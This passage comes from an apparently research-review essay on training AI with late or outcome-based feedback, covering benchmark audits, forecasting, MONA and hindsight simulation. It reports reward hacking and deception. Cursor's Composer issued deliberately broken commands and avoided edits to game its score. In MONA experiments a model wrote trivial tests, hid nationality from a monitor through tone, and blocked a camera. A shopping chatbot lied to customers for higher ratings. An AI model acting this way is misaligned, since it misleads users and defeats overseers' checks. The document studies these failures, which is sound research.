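| Wrong reinforcement, recalibrated judge | 30–36% | 30–36% | 30–36% |

By step 128, the static judge performed worse than chance. The policy had moved towards proposals that the judge overrated, as in the overoptimisation experiments.

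At step 16 both judges still had the same 100 results, so recalibration cannot explain why the static version did better then. Some of the later differences may also come from the two training runs rather than the judges. Lin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same proposals with the old and the new results in the prompt. At step 64 the judge ordered pairs of proposals correctly 49% of the time with the old results and 64% with the new ones. At step 128 the figures were 44% and 61%. Since the proposals were identical, the new evidence must explain the difference.

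Recalibration corrected the judge's error about one change, which altered how much text one family of small models processed before each update. None of the original 100 results tested this change, and the judge gave it a reward of between +0.7 and +1.25, when its real value was about −1.46. In the static version, the share of proposals for that family that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the recalibrated version, the researchers tried the change seven times after step 16, and five of the trials did worse than the reference. The judge then scored it at −1.66. The share still climbed to 45% at step 24, but fell to 8% by step 64.

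The results depended heavily on which proposals the researchers tested. When they tested random proposals instead of those the judge rated highest, the final policy's average gain on one group of tasks fell from 17.06 to 10.84 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The random tests missed the harmful change in the first round, so the judge kept rewarding it until the second round, after step 40. The policy responded slowly, and the change's share peaked at 80% at step 48 before it fell. One random test also misled the judge because a different change happened to improve the only model the researchers tried it on. The judge began to reward that change elsewhere, where it did harm on average. A correction based on one experiment can therefore introduce a new error, just as a single replication can mislead a scientific field.

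The new results did not change past rewards, but in this case their effect on later rewards was enough to reverse what the policy had learned. Between steps 40 and 96, only 69 real experiments helped the judge score more than 14,000 proposals. But even the recalibrated judge wrongly reinforced about a third of the proposals it favoured.

The setting also made correction unusually easy. The 200 experiments behind the main results took about 340 hours, or less than two hours each on average, and each produced a number that needed no interpretation. The verdict on the supplement study took six years. The experiment supports updating a judge when real-world results arrive quickly, but it cannot show what to do when they are slow to arrive.

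### Faulty tests in long use

Automatic tests can also contain mistaken judgments by the people who wrote or approved them. Public benchmarks, sets of problems for comparing models, offer some evidence of how long such mistakes last. Developers use similar tests to reward models during training, where a mistake would change the model as well as its score.

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, measures how well models fix real faults in open-source software. A fix passes if the software then passes tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems. Three of them judged each problem independently, which is about as much expert attention as a journal gives a manuscript. OpenAI kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

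About eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the company had selected problems that were difficult for a model, but the 82 flawed problems show that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 were faulty.

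In one problem, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the instructions. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail. In another, the tests checked for three faults when the instructions described only one. Using such tests as rewards would penalise correct work and favour models that remembered the original fix. OpenAI found signs of such memory in every leading model it examined.

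OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too, as reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were classed as broken. A separate group of engineers, who formed their own view of each task before reading the automated analysis, identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

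The scores might have raised suspicion earlier. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

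Someone outside these companies had also noticed the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an account of an audit that found 15–24% of the benchmark's tasks unsolvable. The account was apparently written the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The auditor told the maintainers and received no reply. As with some of the machine-learning papers that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, finding the error did not lead to an immediate correction.

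The people who write a mathematics benchmark can get answers wrong, even though the subject seems safer for automatic checking because a problem usually has one right answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores once people had checked them. It released the corrected version in June, and reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that 42% of the problems had errors. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

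Epoch AI's review followed much of the procedure for correcting labels. Software flagged suspect items, people judged them again, and new scores replaced the old ones. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every coding leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes audit results, the tests' hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset. A similar record for training rewards would make it easier to see which updates had relied on a faulty test.

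### Errors that nobody looks for

OpenAI began its first audit because progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. It looked at problems that a model had often failed. This method is good for finding tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad work, because a model that passes such a test appears to have succeeded.

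In the second audit, overly lenient tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Errors of this kind matter most in training, where rewarding bad work leads to more of it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators made such errors more often as the model learned to win their approval.

Comparing many models' answers can help find wrong labels. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Yue and Vance gave twelve models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark published in 2020. The official answer was wrong for 63 of the 69 questions where it was disputed. But if the models had all learned the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, they would have agreed with the key, and nobody would have checked the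 question.

The rater's label on the supplement analyses is just as hard to spot, because it agrees with most of the other labels. The developer has no reason to change it until the larger trial's results come out, or until someone suspects that raters trust a confident tone and collects evidence to test this.

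## Training on outcomes that arrive later

Once the results of the larger trial are available, the developer no longer needs a rater's opinion of the two supplement analyses. The results show that the confident analysis was wrong, and the developer can use that fact directly in training. This is outcome-based feedback, which rewards an output for what it led to rather than how it looked.

Some outcomes arrive within seconds, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers routinely train on these outcomes, which are a poor substitute for post-publication correction because a program can pass its tests and still have faults that the tests' author overlooked. Other outcomes take months or years, such as whether a treatment helps patients or a claim replicates. A late outcome can reveal something that nobody knew when the model wrote the output, which is why late correction is valuable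 in science.

### Learning from users within hours

Cursor, the code-editor company, trains on outcomes that take seconds or hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

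0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The new model, trained with a more complicated version of this reward, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Accepting a suggestion is still a quick judgment that may be wrong. Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour and is closer to a real outcome. When Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer on live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, and the company measured them on its own product. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed its fault, and a fault that appears a year later comes too late to affect a five-hour training cycle.

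### What waiting costs

A developer who wants the later verdict has to let the model keep working without it. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much this costs a program that makes the same kind of choice again and again. They measure the cost as regret, the extra reward the program would have collected by making the best single choice every time. In the stochastic setting, where the odds of each outcome never change,

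regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × E[Gᵢ].

Here Δᵢ is how much worse choice i is, on average, than the best choice, and E[Gᵢ] is the expected maximum number of verdicts on choice i outstanding at once.

The proof uses a procedure that runs a learning algorithm designed for instant feedback. Each time the algorithm selects a choice, the procedure checks whether an unused verdict on that choice has already arrived. If so, the algorithm learns from it at once. If not, the procedure repeats the choice until a verdict on it arrives. The algorithm learns exactly as it would without delay, and the only extra loss comes from the repeated choices, which cannot outnumber the outstanding verdicts.

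Suppose a model writes 1,000 analyses a day, and a careless analysis earns 0.2 points less than a careful one. If verdicts take a day, at most 1,000 analyses are awaiting one, and the model can lose up to 200 points because of the delay. If verdicts take two years, 730,000 analyses are waiting and the loss can reach 146,000 points. That loss averages only 0.02 points per analysis over 20 years of work. Over the first two years it averages 0.2 points, the whole difference between careless and careful work, because the model has no verdicts to learn from during that time.

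In this setting, a delay adds a fixed amount to regret, which becomes negligible if the program runs for long enough. A delay is worse in the adversarial setting, where outcomes may change in any way over time, because it multiplies the bound on regret. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, a constant delay of 99 steps makes the bound ten times as large.

Research does not fit the milder case well, because the formula assumes that the list of choices is fixed and that delays are unrelated to outcomes. Researchers tend to replicate surprising claims sooner than dull ones, and many false claims never receive a verdict. Joulani and colleagues also point out that their result is only an upper limit. Researchers have proved a matching lower limit only for programs that also learn how the choices they rejected would have turned out.

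AI development adds a scheduling problem. Suppose a developer runs 90-day training runs back to back, and it takes two years to find out whether an analysis was right. The first verdicts, on analyses from the first day of the first run, arrive on day 730. By then the developer has finished eight runs and started a ninth, so those verdicts concern the work of a model that it has since retrained eight times.

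A verdict that arrives two years late is hard to use as a reward because the policy-gradient formula holds only for outputs sampled from the current policy. Jackson and colleagues say this is why the company collects fresh data from each new version of Tab, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. A developer can reweight an old output by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it, but these weights quickly become extreme. If the current model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight is about 145, and if 1% lower, about 0.007. A few old outputs would dominate the update. The late verdict is probably more useful for correcting a stored label or updating the judge.

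### Using events that have already happened

Developers can avoid the wait by asking the model to predict past events without showing it how they turned out. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from December 2023 about whether SpaceX would return a spacecraft from orbit by June 2024. The answer became known in March 2024. A model whose training text ends in November 2023 has to forecast the answer, but a model with later training text may remember it. Each new generation of models therefore makes some old questions useless.

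In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. For each example, they chose a cut-off date, gave the model only news from before it, and asked for the probability of a later event. Every outcome became known after the model's own training text ended. A separate language model, which did not see the forecasts, used later news to determine whether each event had happened.

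The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting the probability it believes. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% receives −0.61 on average, while a forecast of 95% receives −0.93. The model made four forecasts for each event, and training reinforced the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the four.

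After training the model on 5,120 events, the researchers tested it on two sets of later questions: 293 written by people for the forecasting website Metaculus, and 500 that the researchers generated from news. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. For example, a model has a large calibration error if events it gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time. Lower values are better for both measures.

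| Questions | Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Metaculus | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Metaculus | Untrained model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| From news | Before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| From news | After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| From news | Untrained model seven times larger | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. On the questions from news, it improved the Brier score by 19%. The starting point was weak, given that always answering 50% scores 0.25. All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, and the paper links to the company's data-generation platform, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the model and the data, so others can check the result.

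A single outcome is weak evidence of how good the reasoning was, because poor reasoning about a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues therefore used questions that a model is unlikely to get right by luck, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They considered waiting for new events too slow for training, so they had language models write questions from about 248,000 past news articles.

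Hiding the answers was difficult. Over 40% of the questions that passed the initial checks contained the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the leaked answer. They rewrote or removed the faulty questions and kept about 52,000 of the original 745,000. They also stopped the model from reading news from the month before an event resolved. Training on the cleaned questions made a model with 8 billion parameters competitive with much larger ones, and its stated confidence also became more accurate on tests unrelated to forecasting.

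The choice of reward also affected how often the model guessed. The model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. Under a version of the Brier score, a correct answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earned −q². A correct answer with q = 0.1 therefore earned only 0.19, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a full point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%. A model that proposes research would need a similar incentive, since useful hypotheses often look unlikely at first.

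These experiments show that models can learn from verdicts that did not exist when they made their forecasts. But the events in Turtel and colleagues' study resolved within days or weeks, and news supplies thousands of such events, far more than research does. The SCORE replications came years after the original papers. Chandak and colleagues also warn that newspapers report some events late, including scientific breakthroughs, so news treated as coming before an event may already hint at the answer.

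The more serious limit is that the archive only contains outcomes of things people did. A developer could train a model to forecast how the larger supplement trial turned out. But if the model designs a new supplement, no past trial has tested it, and someone has to run one. The same is true of a new experiment or AI training method. Developers can therefore use past outcomes to train a model to judge similar work, but not to reward the model's own new proposals.

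### Replaying a simulated business

A simulator can supply outcomes for a model's own decisions. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put language models in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. Some consequences take weeks to appear. A restaurant that receives less than it ordered, for example, may order less later. The model can cover shortfalls with emergency purchases, but these cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price and use up cash.

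Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. The models also did not reliably act on delayed consequences they had noticed. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 simulated quarters. The models connected falling orders with their own earlier shortfalls in 69 of those quarters, and they also extended protection to every customer within three days in only 12 of the 69.

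The researchers then trained a model with 27 billion parameters. An earlier attempt had rewarded the model's daily restocking decisions, which raised the daily scores but lowered profit over the quarter. This time, they took saved runs by other models, restored each business to a morning between days 60 and 85, and had the model continue from there to the end of the quarter four times. Each continuation had the same history and faced the same random events as the saved run, so any difference in final profit came from decisions after the restart. A continuation received a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the saved run and 0 otherwise.

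They chose this crude yes-or-no reward after trying profit itself as the reward. A crashed run counted as a $65,000 loss, so a single crash made the other three continuations look excellent even when they had done badly. The share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with the profit reward, whereas 94% finished with the yes-or-no reward.

Bansal and colleagues tested the model for 12 quarters on a business it had not seen in training, using the same instructions before and after.

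| Result on the unseen business | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter it withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The model became steadier, but the gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance, and the business still lost money. The model had learned to protect its customers, but it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency stock because it had not bought enough at the normal price. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, spent $4,190 on emergency stock in the same business and made a profit.

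Training used only 64 continuations, so this is an early result. The delays were also fairly short, since each restart left 5 to 30 days of business to simulate. The researchers, who work for the company Oro AI, based demand and prices on public data but wrote the rules for how customers and suppliers react themselves. The model can therefore learn what follows from those rules, but not whether real restaurants behave that way. In a new field of research, nobody knows the rules well enough to write such a simulator.

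### Getting the outcome by influencing it

Rewarding a distant outcome can also train a model to influence that outcome in ways the developer did not intend. A model rewarded whenever its scientific claims replicate could learn to do careful work, but it could also learn to make claims too obvious to fail, to choose measures that favour them, or to describe its methods so that a replication repeats its mistakes. A developer who looks only at the final result may not notice these strategies. Even a forecaster might affect what it forecasts. A published forecast that a bank will fail, for example, could frighten its customers into withdrawing their money. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the field's open problems.

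Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of actions that the developer would not want, and no single action is enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards.

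MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be.

The overseer considers an action's future effects, but training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action. A model can still learn to make long-term plans if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective the model has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by misleading the overseer.

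MONA was tested in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting rather artificial.

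In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor did not detect this. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed the applicant to an English woman and left everything else the same, it warned of an "extremely low margin". With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

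The remaining setting was a simple grid in which a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Programs that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box, push the other in, and then push in the blocking box for a second point. The program that optimised only one step ahead, guided by a good overseer's estimate, pushed in a single box as intended.

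The loan experiment also showed why the overseer must not rely on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the result in place of the overseer's estimate. The hidden signals came back because the copy also responded to the summary's tone, and summaries that conveyed nationality led to better decisions.

### Whether to trust results or foresight

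MONA can reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Scientific work that looks wrong at first but later proves right would face the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose plans people cannot follow. They do not recommend it for today's systems, where they expect developers can detect and fix most reward hacking.

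MONA also gives up the advantage of late outcomes, because its reward is foresight feedback, which depends entirely on what the overseer can recognise at the time. If the overseer trusts a confident tone, MONA will reward the confident supplement analysis. It does not address reward hacking within a single step, such as flattering the user or giving the kind of persuasive wrong answers that misled evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

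Defenders of outcome-based training can reply that a model can flatter raters more easily than it can change results. A well-written analysis may persuade a referee, but it will not make the supplement work. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly that poor work is less likely to pass with real users than in a simulated test. They say that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

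The company's own experience shows why that condition matters. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In both cases the model exploited the way the company turned users' reactions into a score, and the company could correct the score because new evidence arrived every few hours. If the results took two years to arrive, a similar exploit could spread through eight training runs before the first ones came in.

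The objection is more serious when the model can affect the result it is rewarded for. If the model forecasts past events, it cannot change them, so rewarding accuracy is fairly safe as long as the answers do not leak. But a model that designs a trial, chooses what to measure and writes up the results can improve its score in many ways without being right. For that kind of work, rewarding the final result is safest when someone else chooses the test and the model cannot influence how they carry it out.

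A developer could also use late outcomes to train the overseer instead of the model. In the grid experiment, more accurate estimates made the one-step program more reliable, and an overseer could learn to make better estimates from past research with known results. MONA allows this because it forbids only rewards that depend on the results of the model's own actions. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a very good predictor brings back some of the danger. In the loan setting, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

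## Predicting or simulating the later verdict

A developer who cannot wait six years for the larger supplement trial can estimate its result now and use the estimate as the reward. The developer can predict the verdict from features of the analysis, or simulate what would happen if someone relied on the analysis, show a judge the simulated result, and then ask the judge to rate the analysis. Either method can produce a reward within seconds, so it fits into ordinary training. How much it helps depends on how much of the later verdict people could already work out today.

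### Standing in for a distant outcome

Economists face a similar delay when they want to know whether a school policy raises adult earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper they first circulated in 2019, combine two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to show the long-term outcome. It records who received the treatment and how they did soon afterwards. The other is an older set of records that shows both early results and long-term outcomes, but not who received the treatment. The older records supply a prediction, called the surrogate index:

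μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The index is the average long-term outcome Y among people with early results s and background x. The estimated effect of the treatment is the average index of the people who received it minus the average index of those who did not.

Suppose smaller classes raise children's mathematics scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1-percentage-point higher chance. The predicted effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points, which can be calculated before the children grow up.

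The method needs three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background, whether someone received the treatment was unrelated to their prospects, as in a randomised trial. Surrogacy means that once we know people's early results and background, also knowing who was treated doesn't help us predict their long-term outcome. Comparability means that early results predict the long-term outcome equally well in the experiment and in the older records.

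Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend, because it requires the early results to capture every way the treatment affects the outcome. For example, smaller classes might also improve children's behaviour, which could raise their earnings without raising their test scores. Researchers cannot detect this from the two datasets alone, since neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

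Surrogacy can fail even when a policy affects the late results only through the early ones. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden factor that affects both early and late results can bias the index. For example, motivated children may score higher on tests and be more likely to finish school. The older records would then make test scores look more important than they are, and the index would overestimate the benefit of a policy that raises scores by drilling children for the test.

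Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. With six quarters of data, they came close to the effect measured over nine years, and the standard error for average employment was 35% smaller. But they could confirm that six quarters were enough only because someone had collected nine years of data. They propose building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later studies can rely on them.

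Online companies have more experience with this kind of prediction, since they run thousands of short experiments but care about what users do months later. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed at a workshop that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In 95% of 200 experiments, for instance, Netflix would have made the same decision about launching a change after two weeks as after two months.

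The exceptions included changes to how platforms measure the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above a comparison group's after three months.

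These exceptions matter for training because a confident but wrong analysis, like clickbait, appeals to readers at first and disappoints them later. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment for finding good early measures or checking them.

In AI training, the treatment is the policy's choice of what to write, the early results are whatever a judge can see, and the outcome might be whether the claim replicates. Surrogacy then requires analyses that look the same to the judge to have the same chance of replicating. This can fail in the supplement study, where a team that planned to measure one aspect of memory can write the same paper as a team that measured twenty and reported the best. A predictor that sees only the papers has to give both the same score, although the second team's result is much more likely to be luck.

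### How well people and machines predict replication

SCORE, the DARPA programme that repeated studies from the social sciences, also tested how well people could predict the results. One group of forecasters, repliCATS, held a structured discussion of each claim before estimating its chance of replicating. Another, Replication Markets, used surveys and markets in which people traded assets tied to the results, with prices serving as forecasts. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, using the best-performing measure for each.

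*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports a median accuracy of 73% for prediction markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for discussion groups (range 59% to 78%). The forecasts covered about 3,000 papers, but the researchers checked them against only 37 replications. With so few, the standard error of an accuracy of 73% is about 7 percentage points, so the results cannot show which method is better.

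Mody and colleagues also found that, given one claim that replicated and one that did not, either method had about a 76% chance of giving the one that replicated a higher rating. Used as a reward, such a forecast would favour the right analysis about three times in four. That would be good enough if the mistakes were random, but not if forecasters tend to overrate the same kind of claim.

People are also too slow to forecast the result of every output in a training run, so a developer would need an automated forecaster. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, describe three that SCORE developed. The systems were built to predict human experts' judgments because few replication results were available. They matched those judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. An automated forecaster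 that imitates partly reliable experts can therefore fail to reproduce their accuracy.

More recent systems have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science started a public competition to forecast replications, with entries ranked by Brier score. The figures below come from its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, and use each team's best entry.

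| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a constant forecast of 50% | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Before the second round, the organisers released the results of the first for teams to train on. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, an account of the first two rounds, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. New teams had joined and others may have improved their methods, so the released results may not explain the whole gain. Still, the gain is consistent with the failure of the SCORE systems, which had learned mostly from experts' opinions.

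The third round used claims about health behaviour instead of the social-science claims from SCORE, and the forecasts became less reliable. Among the claims with the most confident forecasts, far fewer replicated than predicted. The lower overall replication rate (46%, compared with 52% and 55% in earlier rounds) and the small sample of 41 claims may partly explain this. But a developer who wants to reward new kinds of research would face a worse version of the problem, because the new field would have no past results.

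Forecasts can capture some of the scepticism that experienced readers have before a study is replicated, but they cannot provide the new data that a replication would produce. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran prediction markets on 28 psychology replications and concluded in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that markets predict the results to some extent, but that running the replications is much more informative.

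### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot to advise shoppers and found that immediate ratings taught it to make false claims. Showing the judge a simulated outcome before it rated the conversation greatly reduced the problem. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation.

Let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and s the state of the world, such as what each television can do. Let U(s, z) be the benefit the shopper can expect if the world is in state s. In simplified notation, the two values are

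foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the shopper's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a world model.

A world model predicts what will happen. Here, it is a language model that simulates the result of a purchase. The shopper's state of mind z appears in both formulas because the chatbot's advice should affect what the shopper buys. But in the foresight value, z also affects how good the purchase seems, so the chatbot can raise its reward by making the shopper too optimistic. In the hindsight value, the conversation is not an input to the world model, so the chatbot cannot use persuasion to improve the prediction.

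The shopper's true benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product, as before. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the shopper pays $1,500 for another suitable one, the benefit is 0.67.

Suppose the shopper wants 8K resolution, no television in the shop has it, and the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does. The shopper becomes 95% sure of this and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth under immediate feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

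Liang and colleagues built a shop with ten types of product. In each conversation the shopper chose among three options, and the chatbot could see a table of the options' features, but the shopper could not. A larger language model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and tested the chatbot on 1,200 new cases.

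The table gives the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Average rating | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training with hindsight lowered the ratings but made the average benefit positive, even when the weaker model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when chatbots recommended restaurants and courses. The effect extended beyond the training task. On tests for invented facts, an 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

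Simulated shoppers might behave differently from real ones, so Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

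| Result with human shoppers | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally. A developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The experiment is good evidence that training on simulated hindsight can help real people, although the purchases were pretend and both chatbots had learned from simulated judges.

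The shop was also a favourable setting for simulation. A table set each television's resolution before the conversation began, so the simulated outcome only had to give the judge information the chatbot already had. In the supplement case, no table records whether the supplement works, and neither the model nor the rater has that information. A language model simulating the larger trial has to rely on existing writing, which may include the original paper and others that cite it. The simulated trial could then confirm the false claim.

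Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model are fairly harmless because they do not depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the prediction. But it may have an incentive to exploit an existing mistake. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand of television always satisfies its buyers, the chatbot can earn a high reward by persuading people to buy that brand. The results with the weaker simulator suggest that such mistakes did little damage in the shop. They could matter much more after long optimisation, or where nobody can look up the right answer.

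A simulation also has to run for long enough. If each step's reward lies within a range of width R and γ is the discount on each later step, Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, so the developer can make the error from stopping early as small as they like by simulating more steps. But the formula holds only if the simulated steps are accurate, and running an inaccurate simulation for longer will not correct it. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

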